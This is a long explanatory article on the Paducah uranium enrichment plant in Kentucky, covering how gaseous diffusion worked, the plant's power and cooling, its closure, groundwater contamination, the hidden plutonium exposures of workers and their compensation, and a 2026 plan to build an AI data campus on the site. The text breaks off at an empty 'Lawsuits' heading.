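# The Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant and the plan to build an AI data campus on its land

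## The plant and how it enriched uranium, 1950–2013

The Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant is a closed uranium enrichment plant in western Kentucky owned by the US Department of Energy (DOE). In July 2026 DOE chose the investment firm Brookfield to build and operate an AI data center campus of up to 1.8 gigawatts on part of the site, and the energy company NextEra Energy to build the power supply. According to DOE's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), private investors will put in more than $100 billion, and the site is suitable because it already has transmission capacity, water infrastructure, fiber connections and available land. Much of this is there because of the uranium plant, which drew well over 1.8 gigawatts at full load and took its cooling water from the Ohio River. The plant also left contaminated buildings and groundwater.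 DOE expects the cleanup to last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026).

### The site and its selection

The plant stands on a 3,556-acre Department of Energy (DOE) property in McCracken County, 10 miles west of the city of Paducah. Figures for the fenced industrial area differ, partly because the boundary can be defined in different ways. DOE's *Paducah Background* puts it at approximately 750 acres, and a 2025 DOE fact sheet puts it at about 615. *DOE Paducah Site Tour* (2012), a set of slides for an industry workshop, shows about 644 acres inside the main security fence and another 194 outside it, with the water treatment plant, landfills and some lagoons. DOE licenses most of its land there to the state of Kentucky as part of a wildlife management area.

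Small farms and fruit orchards occupied the area until World War II. The government then assembled 16,126 acres for the Kentucky Ordnance Works, where the Atlas Powder Company made TNT until the war ended. The land later passed to the General Services Administration, which manages federal property.

In 1950 President Harry Truman directed the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency then in charge of making nuclear weapons, to expand production. The country had one gaseous diffusion plant, at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and needed another for the expansion. The AEC began its search with eight government-owned sites and approved the one at Paducah on October 18, 1950. A third plant, near Portsmouth, Ohio, followed a few years later.

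The federal government already owned the land, and the Ohio River could supply cooling water. Politics may also have helped the site's selection. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility, built its Shawnee coal plant just north of the enrichment plant, chiefly to power it. TVA attributes Shawnee's location largely to the influence of Alben W. Barkley, a Kentuckian and Truman's vice president. Because Shawnee was built mainly to serve the enrichment plant, Barkley's influence on its location is hard to separate from any influence he had on the AEC's choice.

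Construction began in 1951, and the plant shipped its first enriched uranium in 1952, two years before construction ended. More than 29,000 construction workers and tradesmen helped build the plant and two power stations, according to the University of Kentucky's *Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant Virtual Museum Now Available*.

### How gaseous diffusion works

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only 0.711% is uranium-235, the isotope (a form of an element with a particular atomic mass) that fissions readily. Most power reactors need fuel with 3% to 5% uranium-235, and enrichment is the process of raising its share. The two isotopes react almost identically, so ordinary chemistry is of little use for separating them. An enrichment plant has to use the difference in their mass, which is slightly more than 1%.

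Gaseous diffusion requires a gas, and uranium is a metal, so the process usually uses uranium hexafluoride (UF6), in which each uranium atom is bonded to six fluorine atoms. UF6 is a solid at room temperature and becomes a gas above about 135 degrees Fahrenheit, according to *Gaseous Diffusion Plants* by Centrus Energy, the successor of the plant's last operator. UF6 arrived at Paducah as a solid in steel cylinders. Workers heated the cylinders with steam in closed vessels and piped the gas into the plant.

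In a gas at a single temperature, collisions keep spreading energy among the molecules until each type has the same average energy of motion, ½mv². A lighter molecule must then have a higher average speed. Every fluorine atom has a mass of 19 units, so a UF6 molecule has a mass of 235 + (6 × 19) = 349 with uranium-235 and 352 with uranium-238. Setting the two average energies equal gives the ratio of the speeds:

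v(light) / v(heavy) = √(352 / 349) ≈ 1.0043

The lighter molecules are therefore about 0.43% faster. When the gas presses against a wall full of very fine holes, the lighter molecules reach the holes slightly more often, so the gas on the far side contains slightly more uranium-235. One pass through the wall can multiply the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 1.0043, which is called the ideal separation factor.

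The wall, which engineers call the barrier, was the hardest part to make. Its holes have to be narrower than the distance a molecule normally travels between collisions, or the molecules collide in the openings and the small difference in their speeds no longer separates them. *Enrichment processes*, a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), puts that distance at about 85 nanometers under typical conditions and suggests holes of about 25. The barrier also has to be only a few thousandths of a millimeter thick, withstand pressure for many years, and resist one of the more corrosive gases in industrial use. American plants used nickel powder, pressed and heated into porous tubes. Governments keep the details secret, so SIPRI's dimensions are estimates from the physics.

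The equipment for a single pass makes up a stage. NRC's *Module 2.0* (2008), a training course from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes the sequence:

1. A compressor pushes UF6 into a converter, a large vessel that holds bundles of barrier tubes.
2. Part of the gas, about half in a typical design, passes through the tube walls to the low-pressure side. This gas is slightly richer in uranium-235 and flows on to the compressor of the next stage up.
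3. The gas that stays inside the tubes is slightly poorer in uranium-235. It flows back to a lower stage for another pass.
4. A cooler takes out the heat that the compressor has added.

A long chain of stages forms a cascade, with enriched uranium leaving at the top and depleted uranium at the bottom. Each backward stream rejoins the forward stream where the two have the same share of uranium-235, so the mixing does not undo earlier separation.

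### From 0.711% to 4.5%

The separation factor applies to the ratio between the isotopes, not to the percentage. At 0.711% the ratio is 0.711 / 99.289, or 0.00716. At 4.5%, a common level for reactor fuel, it is 4.5 / 95.5, or 0.0471, which is 6.58 times as high. The number of ideal stages, n, follows from

1.0043ⁿ = 6.58, so n = ln 6.58 / ln 1.0043 ≈ 440

No real stage reaches the ideal. As the gas moves along the tubes it loses uranium-235, so whatever diffuses late comes from a poorer mixture. SIPRI calculates that if half the gas goes through, this effect alone cuts the gain per stage from 0.43% to about 0.30%. Barriers are imperfect too, and an assumed efficiency of 70% brings the gain down to about 0.21%. The NRC's figure for what plants achieved in practice is lower still, about 0.14%. The same formula then gives very different cascades:

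| Gain per stage | Basis | Stages from 0.711% to 4.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43% | Ideal separation factor | about 440 |
| 0.30% | Half the gas passes through the barrier (SIPRI) | about 630 |
| 0.21% | The same, with a barrier 70% efficient (SIPRI) | about 900 |
| 0.14% | Gain achieved in practice (NRC) | about 1,350 |

These counts leave out the stages below the point where fresh uranium enters, which recover some of the remaining uranium-235 from the depleted stream. Including those stages, SIPRI estimates that producing reactor fuel enriched to 3% takes 1,290 stages. Weapons-grade uranium would take more than 3,500. Paducah had 1,760 stages in its main buildings, enough for reactor fuel but far too few for weapons-grade uranium.

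### Buildings, electricity and heat

Four process buildings held those 1,760 stages. Each of the two larger ones is about 1,100 feet long, 970 feet wide and 83 feet high, and the four together cover 74 acres. Operators grouped the stages into cells, usually of eight to ten, which they could shut off from the rest of the cascade for repairs. A heated housing around each cell kept the UF6 from freezing onto the metal. About 400 miles of process piping ran through the plant.

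Each compressor had its own electric motor, the largest of which had 3,300 horsepower, or about 2.5 megawatts. The gas loses pressure every time it crosses a barrier, and the next compressor restores it, so a plant with 1,760 stages compresses much of the same gas repeatedly. Leaks were a hazard at every compressor shaft. In 1956 a shaft seal failed in the building where workers drew off the product, and the escaping gas reacted with lubricating oil, starting a fire that spread to the roof.

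An NRC diagram of the plant set up for 4.5% fuel allows a calculation of what all this cost in energy. On 1,800 megawatts, Paducah would take in about 30.3 metric tons of natural uranium a day and turn out 3.0 tons of product. That comes to some 14,000 kilowatt-hours for each kilogram of fuel-grade uranium. The other 27.3 tons left as depleted uranium, nine kilograms for every kilogram of product, which is why the site accumulated tens of thousands of steel cylinders. (The 1,800 megawatts happen to equal the maximum draw of the planned AI campus.)

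The enrichment industry measures output in separative work units (SWU), which count the separation done regardless of the product's grade. In the same diagram, the plant produces 19,251 SWU a day, so each SWU takes about 2,240 kilowatt-hours. SIPRI gives a general range of 2,300 to 3,000 for gaseous diffusion, so Paducah was fairly efficient for a method that uses a lot of electricity.

DOE's 2012 slides list a peak design capacity of 3,040 megawatts, but the plant seldom needed that much in its later years. Its normal load in 2012 was 1,600 to 1,700 megawatts, falling to 900 in summer. The operator set production partly by the price of electricity. To help adjust production, operators could temporarily freeze UF6 out of the stream in vessels in the cascade, instead of using power to push it upward.

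In the early 1950s no existing power station could carry such a load, and the AEC divided the job between public and private suppliers. TVA authorized the first four units at Shawnee in January 1951. That May the AEC contracted with Electric Energy, Inc., a company owned by five private utilities, for 500 of the 1,000 megawatts it then required at Paducah, according to a later amendment to the contract (Law Insider, *Modification No. 12*, 1987). Electric Energy built its plant across the Ohio River at Joppa, Illinois. Time reported on the "race" between the two projects, which TVA's chairman, Gordon Clapp, cited as evidence that private enterprise was not always more efficient than government. Both projects finished late. Shawnee's first unit started in April 1953 and its tenth by October 1956. The enrichment plant was at one time TVA's third-largest customer, after Nashville and Memphis.

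More than 90% of the electricity ended up as heat. In each converter, liquid refrigerant (R-114, a type of Freon) boiled in a coil and carried the heat away as vapor. The vapor rose to a condenser, where water cooled it back into a liquid that ran down to the coil. The warmed water went to cooling towers, one set for each process building, where part of it evaporated. At peak operation the site needed about 30 million gallons of water a day. Hot water from the process also heated nine other buildings, including the offices and the cafeteria, all of which needed a new source of heat once enrichment stopped.

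### From weapons to reactor fuel

Paducah did the first of three steps in enriching uranium for the weapons program. It enriched uranium to about 2% and sent it to Oak Ridge, which could raise it to 93%, and to Portsmouth, which could exceed 97%. This division was sensible because the early steps handle the most material and need the largest equipment. Until 1964, UF6 entered the three-plant system at Paducah, according to EECAP's *Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant Information*. Some of the early feed was uranium recycled from reactors, which brought in radioactive contaminants not found in natural uranium.

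The plants' work for the weapons program largely ended in 1964, and they turned to fuel for commercial power stations. Paducah continued to do the first part of the enrichment. Even in the 1990s, its license allowed enrichment only up to 2.75%, and Portsmouth then enriched the uranium to the level customers wanted.

The AEC and its successors, the last of them DOE, ran the plant until 1993. In 1992 Congress created the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), a government-owned company, to lease the Paducah and Portsmouth plants and sell enrichment as a business. USEC took over at Paducah on July 1, 1993, and became a private company in July 1998. DOE kept the land and the responsibility for contamination from earlier operations. The NRC began regulating safety at both plants in March 1997.

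USEC became a private company in a poor market. By late 1999, highly enriched uranium from Russia and new enrichment capacity in Western Europe had produced a worldwide surplus, and USEC was running its two plants at about 25% of capacity. It decided to keep only one. The NRC approved Paducah for enrichment to between 4% and 5% in March 2001, and USEC stopped enriching at Portsmouth that June. Paducah's old arrangement had too few stages to reach the higher level, so USEC fed partly enriched uranium through the cascade a second time and made about 20 other physical changes.

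### Closure

The competing technology was the gas centrifuge, a cylinder that spins UF6 so fast that the heavier molecules concentrate near the wall. In SIPRI's example, a centrifuge with a radius of 10 centimeters turning 800 times a second has an ideal gain of 14.7%, more than 16 times the corresponding value for gaseous diffusion. Real centrifuges achieve less because nearly all the gas lies in a thin layer at the wall, and engineers needed many years to make the machines reliable. But a centrifuge plant needs far fewer steps in sequence, and it does not have to recompress the whole gas stream at each of a thousand or more barriers, as a diffusion plant does.

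USEC therefore had no engineering fix for Paducah's electricity costs. In 2012 it was spending about $500 million a year on power for a plant with about 1,200 USEC employees, or more than $400,000 per employee. Based on the loads DOE listed that year and the NRC diagram's figure of 2,240 kilowatt-hours per SWU, power cost very roughly $80 to $90 per SWU, excluding wages and repairs. The surplus of enriched uranium would have hurt any producer, but USEC's power costs left it little room to lower its prices.

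USEC had planned to close the plant in 2012, but an arrangement to enrich depleted uranium for TVA and Energy Northwest, a utility in Washington state, kept it open for another year. DOE rejected a further extension, and on May 24, 2013, USEC announced that it would begin shutting down enrichment at the end of the month, according to news compiled at the time by the WISE Uranium Project.

USEC had been western Kentucky's largest industrial employer. In 2012, about 800 other people worked at the site for DOE and its contractors, whose work included the cleanup. Peak employment is less certain. EBSCO's *Kentucky's uranium enrichment facility* gives a peak of about 1,700 employees, while the University of Kentucky gives 1,700 as the average from the early 1950s to 2013, including cleanup staff. If the university is right, the peak must have been higher. USEC's lease continued for more than a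 year after production ended, and DOE took the buildings back on October 21, 2014.

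## How the soil and groundwater became contaminated

Most of the pollution at Paducah came from cleaning equipment, converting uranium from one compound to another, running a very large electrical system and disposing of waste. The enrichment itself took place inside sealed pipes and vessels. The two main contaminants in the groundwater are trichloroethylene (TCE), a cancer-causing solvent that DOE's documents call trichloroethene, and technetium-99, a radioactive by-product of fission. Uranium and polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, are more of a concern in ditches and creeks than in groundwater.

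### Solvent from the C-400 building

UF6 reacts with oil, as the 1956 fire showed, so cascade parts had to be free of grease. Workers cleaned parts at C-400, a building about the size of a city block, from 1952 until 2014, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2023). The plant used TCE as a degreaser until 1993, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Paducah Site Annual Site Environmental Report 2024* (2025).

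Large volumes of TCE leaked into the ground and collected near the building's southeast and southwest corners, according to National Driller's *Ground Water Contamination Agreement Reached for Paducah* (2005). The total is uncertain, but more than about 8,300 gallons must have leaked across the whole site, because DOE had removed that much by the end of 2024 and high concentrations remained. The amount removed may include some other solvents.

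Regulators measure TCE in micrograms per liter of water (µg/L). A microgram is a millionth of a gram, so 1 µg/L is about one part per billion. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limit for drinking water is 5 µg/L. The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) uses the same concentration to mark the edge of a TCE plume, or body of contaminated groundwater, in *Trichloroethene and Technetium-99 Groundwater Contamination in the Regional Gravel Aquifer* (2023).

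The water beside C-400 exceeds that limit by a very wide margin. In April 2021 a monitoring well there held 272,000 µg/L:

272,000 / 5 = 54,400

Diluting one liter of this water to the limit would take more than 54,000 liters of clean water. The ratio is a guide to how much solvent is left to spread, but it is a poor measure of exposure because nobody drinks from the well.

Some earlier readings were higher. The U.S. Department of Energy's 2019 edition of the same report gives 1,400,000 µg/L (1.4 grams per liter) for a well near the southeast corner in September 2012. That is slightly more solvent than water can normally dissolve at room temperature, so there was probably undissolved solvent in the sample or very close to the well. For another well nearby, the 2019 edition gives a 1991 peak of 550,000 µg/L, but the 2023 edition gives 360,000.

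### The ground beneath the plant

The plant stands over an old river valley. Rivers first filled the valley with gravel and sand. Later, sediment from melting glaciers choked the Mississippi and Ohio valleys and dammed the smaller valleys that fed them, and fine silt and clay settled in the lakes that formed. The result is a layer of fine material on top of a layer of coarse material, which largely determines where a leak goes. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Groundwater Protection Plan for the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant* (2021) describes the sequence:

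| Layer, from the top | Thickness | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Loess | 5 to 25 feet | Silt and clayey silt |
| Upper Continental Deposits | 15 to 55 feet | Clayey silt with scattered pockets of sand and gravel |
| Regional Gravel Aquifer | About 30 feet on average, up to 70 | Gravel and sand |
| McNairy Formation | About 225 feet | Interlayered sand, silt and clay |
| Bedrock | Not given | Limestone |

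The top two layers are together roughly 20 to 80 feet thick, and the gravel lies beneath them. The pockets of sand above the gravel are poorly connected, so water in the upper deposits moves mainly downward. Once in the gravel, it flows north toward the Ohio River, 3.5 miles from the site. Some of it surfaces sooner, in Little Bayou Creek near TVA's Shawnee plant. The gravel is thin or absent beneath the river, so DOE considers it unlikely that groundwater crosses to the Illinois side.

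The gravel is also the main aquifer for local wells. Its hydraulic conductivity, a measure of how easily water passes through it, is 100 to 1,000 feet per day. The water itself moves much more slowly because the slope that drives it is gentle. Suppose that the water level falls 1 foot in every 2,000 and that a quarter of the gravel is open pore space. With a conductivity of 500 feet per day, the speed is then

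500 × (1 / 2,000) / 0.25 = 1 foot per day

or a mile in about 14 years. The slope and the pore space are only illustrative values, but at anything like this speed, solvent that leaked in the 1950s or 1960s had time to travel well past the plant by the late 1980s.

### How TCE moves

TCE is much heavier than water. DOE's removal totals work out at 12.1 pounds per gallon, compared with 8.3 for water. It also dissolves poorly, so most of a large leak stays a separate liquid. Gasoline would float when it reached the groundwater, but TCE keeps sinking:

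1. The solvent seeps down through the silt and leaves droplets behind in the fine pores.
2. Some of it finds a more direct path and enters the gravel quickly.
3. In the gravel it continues to sink and can form pools.
4. Groundwater flowing past the droplets and pools dissolves a little of the solvent at a time and carries it north.

The upper silt therefore slowly releases contamination into the gravel below. ITRC's *Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant (PGDP) Groundwater, Kentucky*, a case study from a coalition that advises on environmental cleanup, identifies this arrangement as a significant limit on how well cleanup methods work there. Dissolved TCE can also soak into silt and clay while concentrations are high, then seep back out once the surrounding water is cleaner.

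A small amount of solvent can keep a plume above the limit. One gallon of TCE weighs about 5.5 billion micrograms, enough to bring 1.1 billion liters of water (about 290 million gallons) to 5 µg/L if spread evenly. That volume is nearly ten days of the plant's water use at its peak.

The pools dissolve slowly and are also hard to find. The well with the 272,000 µg/L reading in 2021 has sampling ports at several depths. Water from another port contained only 97 µg/L in December 2018. Conditions may have changed between the samples, but a well can clearly be close to a large amount of solvent even when a sample from it contains little.

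TCE breaks down into other chemicals, including vinyl chloride, which also causes cancer. DOE does not map these chemicals separately because very high TCE concentrations can keep laboratory tests from detecting them. In samples from 2021 and 2022, DOE found no breakdown product above the drinking-water limit for that chemical outside the TCE plumes. Inside the plumes, the concentrations of some breakdown products are unknown.

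### Technetium, neptunium and plutonium from recycled uranium

The technetium-99 at Paducah arrived in uranium recovered from used reactor fuel. The government ran reactors to make plutonium and tritium for nuclear weapons. Planners considered uranium scarce when that work began, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex, a weapons plant at Oak Ridge, so the government recovered more of it from the used fuel. The chemical process that separated the uranium left small amounts of other radioactive elements in it. Oak Ridge National Laboratory traces the impurities at the three diffusion plants to uranium from reactors at Savannah River, South Carolina, and Hanford, Washington.

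Paducah received about 90,000 metric tons of this uranium, according to a 1999 DOE account quoted by the WISE Uranium Project. The work resumed in 1969 after a break and continued through 1976. DOE estimated the impurities in the whole amount as follows:

| Impurity | Total | Per 1,000 metric tons of uranium |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 328 grams | 3.6 grams |
| Neptunium | 18.4 kilograms | About 200 grams |
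| Technetium-99 | 661 kilograms | 7.3 kilograms |

A feed plant on the site converted the uranium from an oxide to UF6, which then entered the cascade. The impurities spread through the plant with it. Some ended up in the cylinders of depleted uranium, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory later studied how to measure them there. The totals in the table are therefore the amounts that arrived at the plant, and only an unknown part of them reached the ground.

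Cleaning contaminated equipment at C-400 is a likely source of the technetium-99 plume, because the plume lies in the central part of the site. DOE also lists leaks, spills, former test areas, buried waste and runoff from scrap metal as known or possible sources of both technetium-99 and TCE.

Technetium dissolves easily and moves with the groundwater, while neptunium and especially plutonium tend to cling to soil. This fits DOE's 2024 list of substances detected in monitoring wells, which includes technetium-99 but not neptunium or plutonium, although the list doesn't show how often DOE tested for them. Plutonium and neptunium are most dangerous when someone inhales or swallows them, so they were a greater concern for workers than for the aquifer.

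Technetium-99 in groundwater is measured in picocuries per liter (pCi/L). One picocurie is the amount of a radioactive substance in which about 2.2 atoms decay each minute. DOE draws the edge of the technetium plume at 900 pCi/L, or about 2,000 decays per minute in each liter.

The 900 pCi/L figure for technetium-99 has a weaker legal basis than the TCE limit. EPA's rule limits the radiation dose from substances like technetium-99 in drinking water to 4 millirem a year. In 1976 the agency calculated that 900 pCi/L would give that dose, but it never issued 900 as a separate limit for technetium-99, as noted in DOE's 2019 edition. Later calculations gave higher concentrations for the same dose. EPA proposed 3,790 pCi/L in 1991 but did not adopt it, and DOE's more recent method gives 1,930 pCi/L.

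The choice of figure affects how bad the contamination appears and how large the plume looks on a map. The highest technetium-99 reading in DOE's monitoring wells in 2024 was 51,000 pCi/L, which is 57 times the 1976 figure but 13 times the 1991 figure. DOE uses the lowest of the three figures, which produces the largest mapped plume.

### PCBs, uranium and buried waste

Manufacturers once filled transformers and capacitors with PCBs because the compounds insulate well and resist fire. The Paducah plant needed a great deal of this equipment because it used so much electricity, and leaking fluid could reach the soil and then the drains. PCBs barely dissolve in water and cling to particles, so they travel mostly with eroded soil and sediment.

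Rain carries contaminants from the east side of the plant toward Little Bayou Creek and from the west side toward Bayou Creek. In 2024 DOE detected PCBs in sediment at between 1.81 and 293 micrograms per kilogram. The highest result was above the 179 micrograms per kilogram below which DOE sees no need to act for recreational users, but far below its action level of 17,900. Signs along both creeks warn about the water, the sediment and the fish.

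Uranium reached the surroundings by several routes. Besides enriching uranium, the plant made uranium metal from depleted UF6, processed that metal and recovered other metals from equipment. These operations produced scrap and waste. Workers buried some of the waste on site and stored contaminated scrap metal in the open, where rain could wash through it. Liquids from plant operations flowed out through ditches.

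Recent samples suggest that uranium moves more over the surface than through the aquifer. In 2024 the highest uranium concentration in DOE's surface water samples was 470 µg/L, compared with 3.5 µg/L in its monitoring wells. The comparison is imperfect because some of the surface water comes from ongoing operations, including the plant that converts the depleted uranium.

The burial grounds and landfills lie above an aquifer that other sources have already contaminated, which makes it hard to tell whether any one of them is leaking. At C-404, a closed hazardous-waste landfill, a sump collects the water that seeps through the waste, and workers pump it out when it is more than 3 feet deep. In 2021, technetium-99 rose in a well beside the landfill. An investigation attributed the rise to technetium already dissolved in the gravel aquifer, according to a landfill monitoring report by the U.S.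 Department of Energy (2022). A review of ten years of samples from around a newer landfill, C-746-U, similarly attributed the TCE and radioactivity in its wells to contamination from upstream. Both explanations are plausible given the direction of flow, but judging whether a landfill is leaking therefore depends on a good understanding of the contamination upstream of it.

DOE has more recently found PFAS, a large group of chemicals that break down very slowly, in groundwater near the site's Fire Training Area. Firefighting chemicals are the most likely known source. The PFAS in the site's tap water probably comes from a different source, because its concentrations are similar to those in the Ohio River, which supplies the tap water.

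### The plumes and the property lines

DOE's maps show three main TCE plumes and a smaller one around two old landfills, C-746-S and C-746-T. According to a DOE cleanup plan, the solvent at the C-400 building is believed to be the source of the Northwest Plume. Newer wells around the building show contaminated water flowing northwest from the north and west sides of the C-400 area but east from the south and center, so C-400 may be feeding the Northeast Plume too.

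The Southwest Plume has separate sources. One was an oil landfarm, where workers spread waste oil on the soil so the oil would break down. TCE in a well there reached 12,200 µg/L in May 2016.

The 2023 DOE report shows how far each plume extended in 2022. In the table, "plant boundary" means the legal no-trespassing line, which DOE last revised in 2018. DOE's maps show this line separately from the fenced industrial area, so the two do not match exactly. The high readings inside the boundary come from DOE's maps and well histories for 2016 to 2018, and earlier peaks may have been higher.

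| TCE plume | High reading inside plant boundary (µg/L) | Highest outside plant boundary, 2022 (µg/L) | Highest off DOE property, 2022 (µg/L) | Length off DOE property | Total area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northwest | 49,500 (2016) | 1,290 | 42.5 | 1.8 miles | 456 acres |
| Northeast | 1,870 (2018) | 241 | 75.2 | 1.5 miles | 751 acres |
| Southwest | 12,200 (2016) | 5.42 | Below 5 | None | 86 acres |
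| C-746-S and T landfills | Not given | 27.5 | None | None | 67 acres |

Together the four cover about 1,360 acres, or a little over 2 square miles. DOE draws the outlines by hand, using samples from about 280 wells and estimating the concentrations between them, so the lengths and areas are approximate.

By far the highest concentrations are inside the old security fence, under and around C-400. The known technetium-99 plume, which DOE marks as groundwater above 900 pCi/L, is also inside the fence. In 2022 it covered about 25 acres, all within the plant boundary. The highest technetium-99 reading in the aquifer outside the boundary was 451 pCi/L, about half of DOE's threshold.

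Between the plant boundary and the edge of DOE's property, the Northwest Plume is the most serious, with TCE at up to 258 times the drinking-water limit. The Southwest Plume barely extends into this land. All these figures are for water in the gravel, tens of feet down. Soil at the surface may be clean above a plume or contaminated where there is no plume.

Only the Northwest and Northeast plumes have spread beyond DOE's property. The TCE is much more dilute there, but in 2022 it still reached 8.5 times the limit in the Northwest Plume and 15 times the limit in the Northeast Plume. Some contaminated groundwater has also come back to the surface. At a seep in Little Bayou Creek, DOE measured 47.5 µg/L of TCE in June 2014, but the level was below 1 µg/L by April 2022. The first sign that contamination had spread beyond DOE's property came in August 1988, when tests found solvents and radioactive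 material in private wells north of the plant.

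## What neighbors and workers learned, 1988–2010s

### Four wells and a water line

The August 1988 tests found TCE and technetium-99 in four private wells. TCE ranged from 1.5 to about 950 µg/L, so the worst well had roughly 190 times the drinking-water limit, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Action Memorandum for the Water Policy at the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant* (1994). Technetium-99 ranged from 25 to about 400 pCi/L, below DOE's 900 pCi/L threshold. The tests could not show how long the households had been drinking the solvent, but it could have been years, because workers at the plant had used TCE since 1952.

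County emergency workers brought temporary water to the affected homes, and DOE then paid to extend a municipal line along Kentucky Highway 358. DOE supplied free water wherever tests could detect the contamination. The detection limits were 1 µg/L for TCE, a fifth of the legal limit, and 25 pCi/L for technetium-99, one thirty-sixth of the 900 pCi/L threshold. Under an order agreed with EPA, investigators began a wider survey in May 1989 and installed more than 80 monitoring wells. By 1994 DOE had identified six contaminated residential wells.

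The plumes were still spreading north, so wells that were clean could become contaminated. DOE considered fitting each contaminated well with a carbon filter for TCE and a resin filter for technetium-99. It estimated that the filters would cost about $1.26 million to install and $408,300 a year to run, and once used they would have become hazardous or radioactive waste. Municipal water cost less, and DOE offered it to every existing home and business between its property and the Ohio River, from Bethel Church Road in the west to Metropolis Lake Road in the east.

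Owners who accepted the offer agreed not to drill new wells or use their old ones, and to let plant staff onto their land to take samples. DOE would pay only "reasonable" water bills, based on how much water the well had supplied in the past, so a farmer who began watering more cattle paid for the extra. Anyone who moved into the area later had to pay their own bills. DOE committed itself only through December 1997, when it would review the policy.

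By the end of May 1994, 96 households and businesses had signed. Of the four that had not, three already had municipal water and one was at the western edge of the area, away from the plumes.

The policy continued after 1997. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant Water Policy Information for Residents & Businesses*, DOE still pays the bills, and the old wells are capped and locked. The ban on using them covers gardening and farming. Regulators call this kind of restriction an institutional control. Because it protects people by keeping them away from the water, it has to last as long as the contamination does.

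In May 1994 EPA added the plant to its National Priorities List of the most serious hazardous-waste sites, usually called Superfund sites. The listing required DOE to negotiate a cleanup agreement with EPA. DOE had already started the cleanup, and it spent about $388 million on it from 1988 through 1999, according to *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2000), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

### Plutonium and the 1999 investigations

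On August 8, 1999, the Washington Post reported that Paducah workers had been exposed to plutonium over the 23 years in which the plant processed recycled uranium. The trade press had written in 1992 about the material shipped from Hanford, but few of the people who handled it knew what it contained.

Energy Secretary Bill Richardson ordered an investigation that month, and on September 16 the administration announced a $22 million compensation plan, according to McLaughlin's *Workers poisoned for decades at Kentucky nuclear weapons plant* (World Socialist Web Site, 1999). The plan covered only Paducah. Representative Ted Strickland of Ohio called it "totally unacceptable" to leave out workers at the Portsmouth plant (*Plutonium Contamination Threat Widens*, EHS Today, 1999).

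DOE's safety oversight office investigated in two phases, the first covering conditions since 1990. Its October 1999 report on that phase criticized contractors for not telling the public about radioactive contamination. Ditches outside the plant, for example, contained plutonium at levels the report called "relatively high," according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Contractors Faulted in Uranium Plant Inquiry*. The investigators found no immediate threat to workers, but some employees disputed this, according to EHS Today's *Paducah Workers Seek the Truth*.

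The second phase covered 1952 to 1990. The team had 12 DOE employees and 11 technical advisers, none of whom had taken part in the plant's past operations, according to a DOE announcement in FAS's *February 2000 News* (2000). They interviewed hundreds of current and former workers and managers and reviewed thousands of records.

Managers had known since at least 1957 that the recycled uranium contained neptunium and plutonium, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Phase II Independent Investigation of the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant* (2000). They did not tell the workers. One reason appears in a March 1960 letter, which recorded that about 300 people at Paducah "should be checked out" but that management hesitated to study the matter closely because the union might demand hazard pay.

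The recycled uranium contained only traces of plutonium and neptunium, but both are far more radioactive than uranium, gram for gram. Some of the work concentrated them in the ash from the feed plant and in the residue left in emptied UF6 cylinders. Workers who handled the ash or residue could receive much higher doses than the average concentration would suggest.

The plant lacked many ordinary precautions. Workers ate, drank and smoked in contaminated areas and did not have to wash before entering the cafeteria. Until the mid-1980s, the plant had no instruments to check people's bodies and clothing for contamination, so workers probably carried some off the site. The plant's health staff seem to have worried little about uranium. In the late 1950s, some volunteered to inhale and swallow measured amounts to find out how quickly the body excreted it.

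The investigators reported that the plant had health and safety programs from the start, and that supervisors moved workers with high levels of uranium in their urine to other jobs. By 1960 the plant monitored everyone's radiation exposure with film badges. Over 38 years it documented only two exposures above federal limits. But it did not separately measure doses to hands and feet, and some workers may have received significant doses there.

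According to published estimates, the plant released about 60,000 kilograms of uranium into the air between 1952 and 1990, three quarters of it before 1965. Those estimates left out some accidental releases and unauthorized venting, so the investigators considered past estimates of the public's radiation dose questionable. They also found that the plant had used contaminated sludge as lawn fertilizer and had dumped contaminated rubble in wildlife areas open to the public.

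The investigation did not assess whether any of this had made people ill. Congress dealt with compensation before anyone completed a mortality study of the Paducah workforce.

### Compensation without proof of dose

In October 2000 Congress passed the Energy Employees Occupational Illness Compensation Program Act. When a worker with cancer files a claim under the act, government scientists normally estimate the person's past radiation exposure, a process called dose reconstruction. The claim succeeds if that exposure was at least as likely as not to have caused the cancer. The estimate is difficult to make when the employer did not measure the exposure properly.

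The law removed that step for workers at the Paducah, Portsmouth and Oak Ridge diffusion plants by placing them in the Special Exposure Cohort. To qualify, workers must have spent at least 250 days at the plants before February 1992, in a job that was monitored for radiation or a comparable one that wasn't. If they develop one of 22 listed cancers, the law presumes that the work caused it. The worker or surviving family receives $150,000, and the program covers a living worker's medical care. A later part of the program pays compensation for illnesses caused by toxic substances, based on impairment and lost wages.

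By May 2009 the government had paid more than $500 million to 4,798 Paducah workers and survivors, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *U.S. Labor Department pays $500 million to Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant workers* (2009). That averages about $104,000 each, including medical benefits. The Paducah total has presumably grown since, because the program is still paying claims. Nationally, the program has received 376,713 applications covering 258,219 cases and has paid compensation in 119,005 of those cases, according to the U.S. Department of Labor (2026).

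These payments are weak evidence of how many people the plant made ill, because cancer is common and the presumption, by design, covers people whose cancer had another cause. Without it, some workers would have been denied payment because the plant's records were incomplete.

### Lawsuits

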